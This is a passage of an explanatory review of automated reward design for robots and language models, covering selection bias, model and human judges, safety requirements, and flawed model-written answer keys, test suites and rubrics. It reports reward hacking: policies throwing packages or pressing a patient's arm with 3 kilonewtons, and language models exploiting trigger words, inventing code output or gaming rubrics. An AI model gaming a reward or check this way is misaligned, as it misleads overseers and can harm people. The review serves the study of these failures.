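Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between candidates. κ_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for three candidates and 1.77 for 16. The table applies the formula to 16 rewards, using invented spreads given in percentage points of success.

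| Real spread | Spread from luck | Winner's measured lead over the average | Real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 17.7 | 0 | 17.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 18.4 | 16.9 | 1.5 |

In the first row all 16 rewards are equally good, yet the best one appears to beat the average by almost 18 points. How much of such a lead is luck depends on the task. On DoorKey-8×8, the choice of reward function explained an estimated 96% of the variance, so the best reward's lead should be mostly real. On Reacher the estimate was 19%, so about four fifths of the lead would be luck.

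Repeated revision adds a similar problem. Suppose a revision actually lowers success by 5 points, and the measured change has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The search will accept the revision about 16% of the time, and in those cases it will appear to improve success by 2.6 points on average. Over many rounds, a search can accept several harmful revisions while its best recorded score keeps rising.

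The remedy is to train new policies with new random seeds under the chosen reward and report only their results. Ma and colleagues did this for Eureka with five new policies. Wang and colleagues also avoid the problem by choosing among candidates in short trials and reporting a separate full training run. URDP's published algorithm returns the reward with the highest training score and has no step for retraining under it, so that score should not count as the expected result.

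Retraining with new random seeds corrects for luck in training but not for a flaw in the score. If the score ignores spills, the search can select a reward that encourages careless lifting, and that reward can score just as well with every new seed. Detecting this requires a measure the search didn't use, such as the judgment of a person or another model watching video of the robot.

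## When a policy scores well under a generated reward, does it do what was meant?

A policy that scores well under a generated reward usually does what was meant on simple robot-arm tasks, but often behaves in ways nobody wanted on harder ones, such as making a humanoid walk or a robot scratch a patient's arm. The evidence comes from studies in which people or vision-language models watched the trained policies. It also shows that scores and rewards written by people can have the same weakness.

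### Why a search favours shortcuts

A success test usually checks where things end up, not how they got there. In the package task from the RDA paper, a humanoid passes the test whether it pushes the package gently to its target with both hands or throws it there. Lee and colleagues found that Eureka's policies threw it.

A shortcut such as throwing is often easier to learn than the intended behaviour, here pushing, so it scores higher after limited training. A search that keeps the highest-scoring policy then selects throwing more often than it turns up. Suppose one generated reward in five leads to throwing, and throwing always outscores pushing. A single reward then produces a throwing policy 20% of the time, the best of eight does so about 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸), and the best of 40 almost always does. In this example, a larger search finds higher scores but selects the intended behaviour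 less often.

Revision can make this worse, because the reward whose policy scores highest becomes the starting point for the next round. Once a throwing policy succeeds every time, its score can't rise, so the success rate gives the language model no reason to change the reward.

### How RDA judges behaviour

RDA replaces the success rate with the judgement of a vision-language model, GPT-5, which also writes the rewards. After training a policy under each reward, it does the following:

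1. It records three attempts by each policy. For each attempt, GPT-5 receives 20 images, the list of subtasks, the reward code and the logged value of each component.
2. GPT-5 describes what the robot did in each subtask and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 with a written reason. The prompt asks it to look for unintended strategies, such as crawling.
3. A program averages the scores over all subtasks and attempts, and the reward with the highest average goes forward.
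4. GPT-5 summarises the recurring faults. It can then reword one subtask and revise the reward code.

The written reasons contain information that a success rate lacks. When the robot pushed the package with its torso, GPT-5 gave full marks for two of the seven subtasks and half marks for the other five, an average of 0.64. It gave one of the half marks because the hands made weak contact, and that reason led to the gate on hand contact in the revised reward.

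The judge isn't fully independent of the reward, though, because its prompt instructs it to support each score with the logged component values. It cited a falling "upright" value as evidence that the robot was crouching. If that component had measured the wrong quantity, the judge could have repeated the mistake.

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka using the same language model, instructions and training budget. RDA also started training from its best earlier policy, but this made only a small difference in their ablation. The table includes the human-written dense rewards that come with each benchmark.

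| Measure | RDA | Eureka | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Success, 4 humanoid tasks | 0.42 | slightly higher | 0.08 |
| Alignment, 12 robot-arm tasks | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Success, 12 robot-arm tasks | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Another model, GPT-4.1, rated alignment from videos. Each task has 60 ratings, from three random seeds with five videos each and four ratings per video. The paper describes dividing each rating, from 1 to 5, by five. This can't give a score below 0.2, but the paper reports 0.08 for one task. If a rating of 1 was instead scored as 0 and a rating of 5 as 1, RDA's 0.70 corresponds to an average rating of about 3.8 and Eureka's 0.47 to about 2.9.

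RDA's advantage in alignment is much larger on the humanoid tasks, probably in part because their instructions give more detail about how to move. A judge that compares behaviour with an instruction can't be expected to penalise a fault that the instruction doesn't rule out. The official instruction for the charger task is to pick up a charger and insert it, so a policy that succeeds has done nearly everything the instruction requires. Lee and colleagues wrote the humanoid instructions themselves, and the one for the package task specifies using both hands, keeping good balance and moving smoothly.

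RDA was the only method to solve the charger task, one of the robot-arm tasks. Its average success was just 0.03 higher than Eureka's, so Eureka must have succeeded slightly more often across the other 11 tasks.

The package task is the clearest example of a policy that succeeds without doing what was meant. RDA's policy reached 100% success within the first two rounds (the paper's text and a figure caption disagree about which), but at that point its alignment was only 0.30 and it was still pushing with its torso. By the last round, its alignment had risen to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

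RDA also needed several rewards to choose from. With one candidate per round instead of eight, average alignment on the charger and package tasks fell from 0.84 to 0.46, even though the model still received written reasons.

GPT-5 guided the search and GPT-4.1 graded the outcome, so these results depend on model judges at both stages. Lee and colleagues used a different model for grading to reduce bias, but both models come from OpenAI and may miss the same faults.

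### What people saw in the videos

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares benchmark scores with human ratings. Two of its authors watched 257 clips of policies that automatic reward-design methods had produced, without knowing which method each clip came from. They used five-point scales to rate completion (whether the robot did the task) and, for most clips, naturalness (whether it did the task the way they expected). The table gives the rank correlation between completion ratings and benchmark scores, along with the average of each, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

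| Tasks | Clips | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (Meta-World) | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Simple control (MuJoCo) | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistance (Assistax) | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Humanoid (HumanoidBench) | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two lowest correlations seem to have opposite causes. On Assistax, where a robot helps a person with tasks such as eating, the raters gave higher scores than the benchmark. They could see the arm reach the person and hold a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away for them to tell whether the tool was touching its target, so the benchmark was probably more accurate. On HumanoidBench, the raters gave much lower scores than the benchmark because it rewarded upright or forward-moving behaviour that they didn't consider walking or crawling.

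The study is small, and its two raters may not represent other people. The 95% interval for the Assistax correlation runs from 0.00 to 0.76, and the humanoid figure covers only two tasks. On the few clips that both raters scored, their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. Naturalness ratings were more consistent for the humanoids, with 70 of 73 at the lowest possible score.

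Across all benchmarks, the raters gave 75 clips high marks for completion, but gave 11 of those (15%) low marks for naturalness. The 15% figure understates how often policies with high benchmark scores behaved strangely, because the raters often gave a strangely moving humanoid low marks for completion too.

### Human-written rewards that pay for hopping backwards

Nine of the 67 humanoid policies in the study scored above 75% on the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some of these policies flailed when they were supposed to walk or crawl.

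Reinforcement learning often finds odd ways of moving, so the training might have been at fault. To test this, the benchmark team wrote two simple control programs by hand. One hopped while facing backwards, and the other rocked in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies, so the reference rewards themselves favour the wrong behaviour.

According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the walking reward favours an upright, standing posture, a speed close to 1 metre per second and low control effort. These are sensible things to reward, but they don't require the robot to face the way it is going or put one foot in front of the other. The designers probably didn't think to exclude hopping backwards, since a person asked to walk wouldn't do it.

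A flaw like this can affect a search even when the language model never sees the human-written reference reward. In this benchmark, most methods rank their candidates by the reference reward on the humanoid, assistance and simple control tasks. A generated reward ranks highly if its policy scores well on the reference reward, so the search favours policies that exploit the reference reward's gaps. If a policy trained on a generated reward scores higher on the reference reward than a policy trained on the reference reward itself, it may only be better at exploiting those gaps.

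### Force and speed are hard to see

One Assistax policy, whose task was to scratch a patient's arm, scored at least 75% on the reference reward. But at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, which is roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain.

The reference reward for this task includes a term for contact force, but a reward summed over an episode is a poor way to enforce a limit. The highest force matters more to the patient than the average. Assistax episodes last 1,000 steps, and the benchmark score is the fraction of steps on which the tool is at its target and a force condition holds. A single step at 3 kilonewtons lowers the score by only 0.001 if that condition includes an upper limit, and not at all if it only requires contact.

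Watching a video wouldn't reliably reveal the problem either. Bodies in a robot simulator are usually rigid, so a tool pressing with 3 newtons can look the same as one pressing with 3,000. The model judge in this benchmark receives only 20 evenly spaced frames, about one for every 50 steps of a 1,000-step episode, so a brief spike in force or a sudden jerk can easily fall between two frames. To estimate speed, a viewer needs to know the time between frames and see how far the robot moves against a fixed background, which is especially hard when its gait is irregular.

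*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also measured how far the ratings of its model judge, Claude Opus 5, were from the benchmark score. Among high-scoring policies, the average gap was about 0.42. Some disagreement is reasonable, because some of the high scores were undeserved, but the average gap for human raters stayed close to 0.23 at every score level. A judge that is less reliable at the top of the scale is a particular problem for a search, which has to distinguish good policies from slightly better ones in its later rounds.

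Some errors came from the recordings rather than the judge. When the benchmark team watched clips, they found that the model had scored some in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and they had to record those again. They recommend giving a judge the measurements it needs, such as velocity when the task is about speed. One of their methods does this and ranked second overall, but it also makes four other changes to RDA, so its ranking doesn't show how much the measurements helped.

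### Putting safety requirements in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to tell the language model what the success measure leaves out. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), an extension of Eureka, tested this with a four-legged robot that learned to walk in simulation and then had to walk in the real world. One version of the prompt asked only for a forward speed of 2 metres per second. The other also asked for a level torso about 0.34 metres above the ground, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits.

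| Prompt | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1.83 m/s | 0.0 m/s |
| Task and safety requirements | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |

Without the safety requirements, the simulated robot dragged its hip and three of its feet along the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line. The search couldn't have detected this from its own score, which at each step was

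exp(−(v − 2)² / 0.25)

where v is the forward speed. At a steady 1.83 m/s this gives 0.89, and at 1.70 m/s it gives 0.70. A search that compared the two policies by this score would therefore have chosen the one that fell over.

Given the longer prompt, GPT-4 wrote a reward that multiplied five components, for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. If the torso is 20 cm too low, the height component is exp(−5 × 0.2), or 0.37, so the robot loses almost two thirds of its reward however fast it goes. The reward from the shorter prompt added penalties for abrupt actions and body rotation to a speed term. It had no height component, so it didn't directly penalize a dragging hip.

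The DrEureka experiment is good evidence that a prompt can correct an omission, but it compares only one final reward for each prompt. The designers also had to know in advance what to ask for, including the right torso height. A more capable model might supply more of these requirements without prompting, but the experiment doesn't test that.

A generated reward may also fail to limit a robot to the speed requested for safety. In another task, where a robot hand turns a cube, Ma and colleagues asked for about 0.25 radians per second for safety but said that faster was acceptable. In the final reward, the component for turning gives 0.25 at the requested speed and approaches 1.25 at higher speeds. This gives the robot a strong incentive to turn the cube faster than the designers preferred, although other components penalise moving or dropping it.

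### Human feedback in Gran Turismo

People can also watch the trained policies and supply missing requirements, as in REvolve. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025; not the Ma behind Eureka) tested a less demanding form of human feedback in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The instruction was to win races while obeying the rules of motorsport and "maintaining good sportsmanship".

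In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions and the system trained agents with five of them. GPT-4.1 compared the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, to find the best one. A person then watched only that agent and wrote comments for the next round.

To evaluate the final agents, Ma and colleagues measured how long each one touched other cars and how long it was off the track. They counted an agent as valid if neither figure exceeded the worst result among five agents trained with the expert-written reward for GT Sophy, a racing program that has beaten top human players. They ran each version of the system ten times.

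| Version | Valid agents | Agents that placed better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Several rewards per round, model comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The difference between ten valid agents and three is unlikely to be due to chance. The version with only one reward per round also did fairly well, which suggests that the human comments, more than the wider search, kept the agents within the limits. All 200 rewards from the main version already contained terms for collisions and leaving the track, so the comments probably helped the model adjust those terms rather than add them.

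The comparison may underrate model feedback. The model was told to describe the driving objectively and not to call any behaviour good or bad, while the person could say what was wrong. The person was also one of the researchers and may have given more useful comments than an ordinary user would.

The study also measured how often the model's choices between agents matched those of ten people who knew the game. The people saw only video.

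| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Another person | 79% |
| Model with video and driving data | 74% |
| Model with driving data only | 71% |
| Model with video only | 63% |

Guessing would match about 50% of the time, so the model got much more from the driving data than from the video, even at ten frames per second. This supports the advice to give judges measurements as well as images. People disagreed with one another about a fifth of the time, which in practice also limits how high a model can score on such tests.

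The same preferences can be used to reject unsuitable rewards before training. In each round, Ma and colleagues kept the five rewards that best agreed with earlier choices. But they found that it took about 100 comparisons for this agreement to predict later results clearly better than guessing. Their searches collected ten comparisons per round, so the filter probably had little effect.

### Limits need their own tests

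Few published studies of generated rewards appear to measure force, smoothness or other safety properties separately from task success. DrEureka's trials on a real robot revealed an unsafe gait only because the robot fell. A robot that walked well while overloading its motors could have passed the same test.

In the Gran Turismo evaluation, an agent that exceeds either limit counts as finishing last, so speed can't make up for collisions as it could under a weighted penalty. A similar test for the scratching robot would record the highest force in each episode and fail any attempt above a safe level. A search could reject rewards that fail this test, but passing would establish safety only in the situations tested.

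Someone also has to choose which quantities to measure. In the racing study, the researchers added time spent off the track to their evaluation after they saw some agents gain places by taking illegal shortcuts.

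## What goes wrong when language models write the rewards that train other language models?

Language models often leave something out when they write rewards for training other language models. Answer keys lack valid answers, test programs reject correct code, and lists of grading criteria lack penalties for false or unsafe statements. The same mistake recurs whenever the same kind of answer comes up, so the model being trained can learn to avoid the mistake or exploit it.

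### How scoring errors enter a training batch

Here the policy is a language model and an episode is usually one answer to one question. The reward comes from a scorer, which may be a program that runs tests, an answer key, or a rubric (a weighted list of criteria that another model checks). When the score depends on an objective check, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

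People used to write most scorers, but models increasingly do. In *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on GPT-5 writes a checking program for a maths or coding question, or downloads a suitable reward model for a translation or chat question. Across a mix of these tasks, Qwen3-8B averaged 47.2 points after training with these scorers, compared with 44.4 with human-written ones and 29.1 before training. The system checks each program's code and runs it before use, but it can still miss errors that don't stop the program from running.

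A scorer can make two kinds of mistake. A false rejection gives no reward to a right answer, and a false acceptance rewards a wrong one. A common training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and gives each an advantage:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The table shows four answers to one question, and the first two are correct.

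| | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scoring | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second answer falsely rejected | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Third answer falsely accepted | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

If the scorer rejects a right answer, training discourages that answer as strongly as the two wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer makes training encourage it as strongly as the two right ones. If the scorer accepts or rejects all four answers, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

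### Models judge answers better than they list them

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, asked whether a model that can recognise a valid answer can also write down all the valid answers. They gave models four kinds of task:

- pick out every word in a list of 15 that fits a rule, such as containing a double letter
- pick out every number in a list that fits a rule, such as being prime
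- list every English word with a given meaning, marked against the dictionary database WordNet
- write a test suite for a programming problem, which they then ran on 1,560 correct and 904 incorrect solutions

The same models also judged single candidates, such as one word or one program. The table gives F1, which combines the share of valid items a model accepts with the share of its accepted items that are valid. The ranges cover four models of 3 to 72 billion parameters from Qwen2.5, an older family of open models.

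| Task | Judging one candidate | Writing the set or test suite |
|---|---|---|
| Words that fit a rule | 0.60–0.77 | 0.26–0.48 |
| Numbers that fit a rule | 0.94–1.00 | 0.66–0.79 |
| Words with a given meaning | 0.33–0.79 | 0.15–0.25 |
| Programming problems | 0.74–0.90 | 0.31–0.59 |

The models left out 42% to 77% of the words that WordNet lists for a meaning. Their test suites rejected at least 94% of the incorrect programs, but also 58% to 81% of the correct ones. In a separate check of 164 suites from the 14-billion-parameter model, 70% ran properly but rejected the reference solution, because the model had got an expected output wrong or invented a requirement.

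Chen and colleagues call omission the dominant error, but the models also added wrong items. In one control experiment on the word lists, a 7-billion-parameter model named an average of 5.5 to 8.5 words, depending on the version and prompt, when only 4.9 were correct.

Omissions are harder to find in review than wrong entries, because the reviewer has to think of what is missing. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in synonym keys, the 14-billion-parameter model caught 86% of the wrong entries but restored only 15% of the missing ones. The 72-billion-parameter model restored 38%, but it also added an average of more than five unsupported words to keys that had nothing missing.

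The models did much better when they could write the rule as code. Three sizes of Qwen2.5 scored between 0.98 and 1.00 when they had to write a Python function that tests for a double letter, instead of listing the words that have one. This works only if the prompt contains an exact rule, so it doesn't work for synonyms, which no short rule can identify.

Most of these results come from models that answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 wrote the word lists almost as well as it judged single words. Reasoning helped less reliably with test suites. Claude Opus 4.8's suites accepted 79% of correct programs, up from 49% without reasoning, but GPT-5.1's accepted 32%, down from 39%, a drop that could be due to chance.

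When a correct reference solution is already available, running each test suite on it and discarding the suites that reject it removes most of the bad ones. This check reduced false rejections to about 5% or less, but only 20% to 39% of the Qwen suites passed. Replacing each wrong expected output with the reference solution's output made many of the discarded suites usable. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%, and they still caught about 95% of incorrect programs.

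### What a model-written key does to training

Chen and colleagues then used answer keys written by the 14-billion-parameter model as rewards. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with either these keys or reference keys, keeping everything else the same. In one task, the smaller model had to give a word with a certain meaning. In the other, it had to give a whole number that fits a rule, such as "between 20 and 80 and divisible by 3 or by 5", which has 29 valid answers. A key that omitted 51 and included 52 would give no reward for a correct answer and full reward for a wrong one.

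| | Word with a given meaning | Number that fits a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers present in the model-written key | 51% | 93% |
| Accuracy before training | 56.7% | 88.8% |
| Accuracy after training on the model-written key | 72.6% | 95.3% |
| Accuracy after training on the reference key | 91.1% | 97.2% |

Models trained with the model-written key scored 18.5 points lower on the first task and 1.9 points lower on the second than models trained with the reference key, and they did worse with all six random seeds on each task. The second estimate is more trustworthy because a program can compute every valid number exactly. On the first task, some answers marked wrong may have been right, because WordNet lacks some synonyms. The reference key also had an advantage there, since it came from the same database used to grade the trained models.

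The word key omitted about half the valid answers, but only about 12% of the trained model's valid answers went unrewarded, presumably because the model mostly gave common words that the key included. Wrong entries in the key did more damage. After training on the model-written key, 18% of rewarded answers were wrong by WordNet's standard, compared with 4% for the reference key.

The problem also affected larger models. Training a 72-billion-parameter model on the same word key lowered its accuracy from 74.0% to 70.1%, while training it on the reference key raised its accuracy to 96.6%. A weak key can therefore make a stronger model worse, at least as measured against WordNet.

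### Why systematic errors are worse than random ones

Some earlier studies found that scoring errors mostly slow training down, but they usually modelled the errors as random. If a scorer randomly rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, a right answer still earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so training still favours right answers, though less strongly. A systematic error depends on what the answer contains, so the model can learn to trigger it.

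In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of scoring errors by training two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They compared a correct scorer with scorers containing planted errors. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the correct scorer.

| Planted error | Result |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower training, similar final accuracy |
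| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower training, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls to almost zero |

A model can work around a systematic false rejection if it has another way to give the right answer. In an extreme test, the scorer rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector with repeated words. Both still learned to do the sums. But a model can't work around the error if the scorer rejects every right answer to a question. This can happen when a test suite has one wrong expected output, because every correct program fails it.

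Systematic false acceptances are more dangerous because they offer an easier way to earn the reward. At the start of training, a genuine attempt at a sum earned about 0.2 on average, while any answer with the keyword earned 1. Once nearly every answer has the keyword, all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

The two keywords led to different results because they came with different habits. Models that learned to write "Certainly" still worked through the sum. Those that learned to write "python" produced code that nobody ran and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

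C(t) = average of A* over the answers that contain t

A* is the advantage an answer would get from a correct scorer. In tests with many three-token phrases, training tended to collapse when a phrase was common at the start and had a negative C(t). Training usually plateaued when a common phrase had a positive C(t), and rare phrases with a negative C(t) tended to disappear.

A reward function's overall error rate doesn't predict how much it will harm training. Reward functions that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer did more harm than those that accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided functions accepted fewer wrong answers at first. The model probably learned from them to aim too high or too low.

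Using a correct scorer on one step in ten mostly repaired the plateaus, but preventing the collapse took a correct scorer on every second step. The errors were planted and tested on a single arithmetic task, so the results show what can happen but not how often it happens with real scorers.

### What generated criteria leave out

Open-ended questions, such as how to treat a patient, have no answer key, so answers are often scored with a rubric. The score is the points an answer earns divided by the total available for good content. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points each for naming three relevant risks. If the rubric has no penalty for recommending a dangerous dose, an answer that does so and names all three risks scores 15/15. With a 10-point penalty, the same answer scores 5/15.

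Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, present a system called RRI that looks for such gaps before training:

1. A model writes a task and a rubric.
2. An adversary, also a language model, reads the rubric and writes an answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible.
3. The same model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric.
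4. If the honest answer doesn't win by at least 0.20, the system revises the task and rubric, up to twice. It keeps a new criterion only if it favours the honest answer.
5. Another model uses the successful exploits to rewrite the prompts that produce later tasks and rubrics.

Nearly 99% of the generated tasks and rubrics failed this test at first. The test is strict, because a rubric fails even if the honest answer scores 0.19 higher.

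Dai and colleagues also collected 12,147 cases from training in which the rubric preferred one answer and a comparison made without the rubric preferred another. A language model sorted the cases by cause:

| Fault | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| No penalty for wrong or unsafe content | about 33% |
| Ambiguous criterion | 29% |
| Expected answer wrong, outdated or only one of several defensible ones | 14% |
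| No reward for good content | at most 1% |

The remaining cases include fabricated citations, which made up 10% of the medical cases. In one business task, an answer that counted the entire market as the firm's own revenue scored 0.68, while the better answer scored 0.32. The most common fault was ambiguous criteria in medicine (35%), missing penalties in law and finance (39%), and faulty expected answers in a set of scientific and business reports (32%). These percentages are shares of known failures, so they don't measure how often a rubric fails. They also depend on one model's labels.

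The list included almost no missing rewards for good content, yet about four fifths of the criteria that RRI's repairs added were rewards. A reward for the correct dose can also separate a good answer from a dangerous one, but it withholds points from the dangerous answer rather than subtracting them.

In one setting, the repairs cut the exploit's average lead over the honest answer from 0.43 to 0.01, but the adversary could still beat most of the repaired rubrics. On a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.533 after training with full RRI, 0.506 with improved prompts but no adversary, and 0.424 with generated rubrics that had none of these improvements. Most of the gain therefore came from parts of the loop other than the adversary.

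### Searching for rewards that teach arithmetic

Eureka's search method also works for training language models. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) used it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The language model Kimi K2 wrote ten reward functions in each of five rounds. Each function was added to three fixed rewards, which checked the format and the final answer, and used to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 steps.

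Three of the five best rewards counted features of the reasoning text without checking the answer. The top one, in simplified form, counts lines:

```python
lines = [s for s in reasoning.split("\n") if s.strip()]
if len(lines) >= 3:   score = 3.0
elif len(lines) == 2: score = 2.0
elif len(lines) == 1: score = 1.0
else:                 score = -1.0
```

With this reward the model solved 64.9% of the test problems, compared with 43.8% with the three fixed rewards alone. The fixed rewards kept correctness important, so in the right format, a correct answer with one line of reasoning earns 9 points in total, while a wrong answer with three lines earns 6.5.

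Ahmadi and colleagues checked whether the model had learned to pad its reasoning. It wrote 6.1 lines on average, though it needed only three. Correct answers had more lines than wrong ones (6.5 against 5.5), and more of those lines contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). They conclude that the model was not padding its answers with empty lines, but the code ignores empty lines, so adding them would not have earned any reward. Splitting one sentence over three lines would have earned it, and their results don't rule that out. Comparing the line counts with those of a model trained without this reward would be more informative.

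The size of the gain is also uncertain. The search ranked rewards by their scores on the test problems, which favours rewards that scored well by luck. Some of the gain may also come from better formatting, because a right answer in the wrong format counts as a failure in the main score. The score for one combination of three rewards rose from 58.5% to 67.7% when the team accepted answers in any format. The team gives no any-format score for the fixed rewards alone.

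Three of the 50 rewards ruined training. One gave a bonus for correct answers with at most 30 words of reasoning, and accuracy fell to 3.0%, because the model learned to skip the reasoning and guess. Another penalised any reasoning that contained the right answer, so the model avoided writing it. The third rewarded reasoning of 100 to 400 characters, which cut off longer solutions.

When the team added five randomly chosen rewards to the fixed ones, accuracy was only 2.4%. They take this as evidence that ranking the rewards drives the gains, but this one random draw included the 30-word bonus. The result is clearer evidence that one bad component can spoil a sum of eight rewards.

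### Adding behaviour rewards or gating them

Summing reward components can go wrong when training language models, as it does with robots. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives a practitioner's account of training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Verma designed the reward by hand, so the example concerns the form of the reward, not how a language model coded it. The reward added a score for correctness to a score for basing the answer on the search results, then subtracted penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and invalid commands.

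After about 500 steps, the model gave exactly the right answer 26.8% of the time on average. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact answers had fallen to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Doubling the maximum answer length only delayed the collapse to step 1,416, so Verma attributes it to the summed reward, which let the model earn points for good-looking behaviour without being right.

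The remedy was to multiply the behaviour terms by a gate that depends on correctness:

R = f + f · σ(f) · b

Here f is the overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1, b is the sum of the behaviour terms, and σ is the logistic function. The gate f · σ(f) is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a right one. The next table uses invented values of b.

| Answer | f | b | Sum | Gated |
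|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with good searching | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Half right, with no behaviour points | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right, with good searching | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.44 |

The wrong answer scores higher than the half-right one under the sum, and the gate reverses that order. This gate is similar to the one in RDA's package reward, but it depends on success instead of hand contact.

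Verma reports that the gated version did better. In a later comparison, training with the plain sum gave worse results but did not collapse, so the gate was not essential to avoid collapse. Training that rewarded only correctness collapsed after about 600 steps, with the model calling the search tool far too often. The behaviour terms were therefore useful, even though adding them directly caused problems.

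The gate also has drawbacks. It switches off the penalties as well as the rewards when an answer is wrong, so a failed attempt with 20 searches scores the same as one with a single search. If the model is almost never right, the behaviour terms have almost no effect, and Verma recommends some other training first. The gate also makes errors in the answer key more harmful, because a model that gives a valid answer missing from the key loses the reward for good searching as well as the reward for being right.
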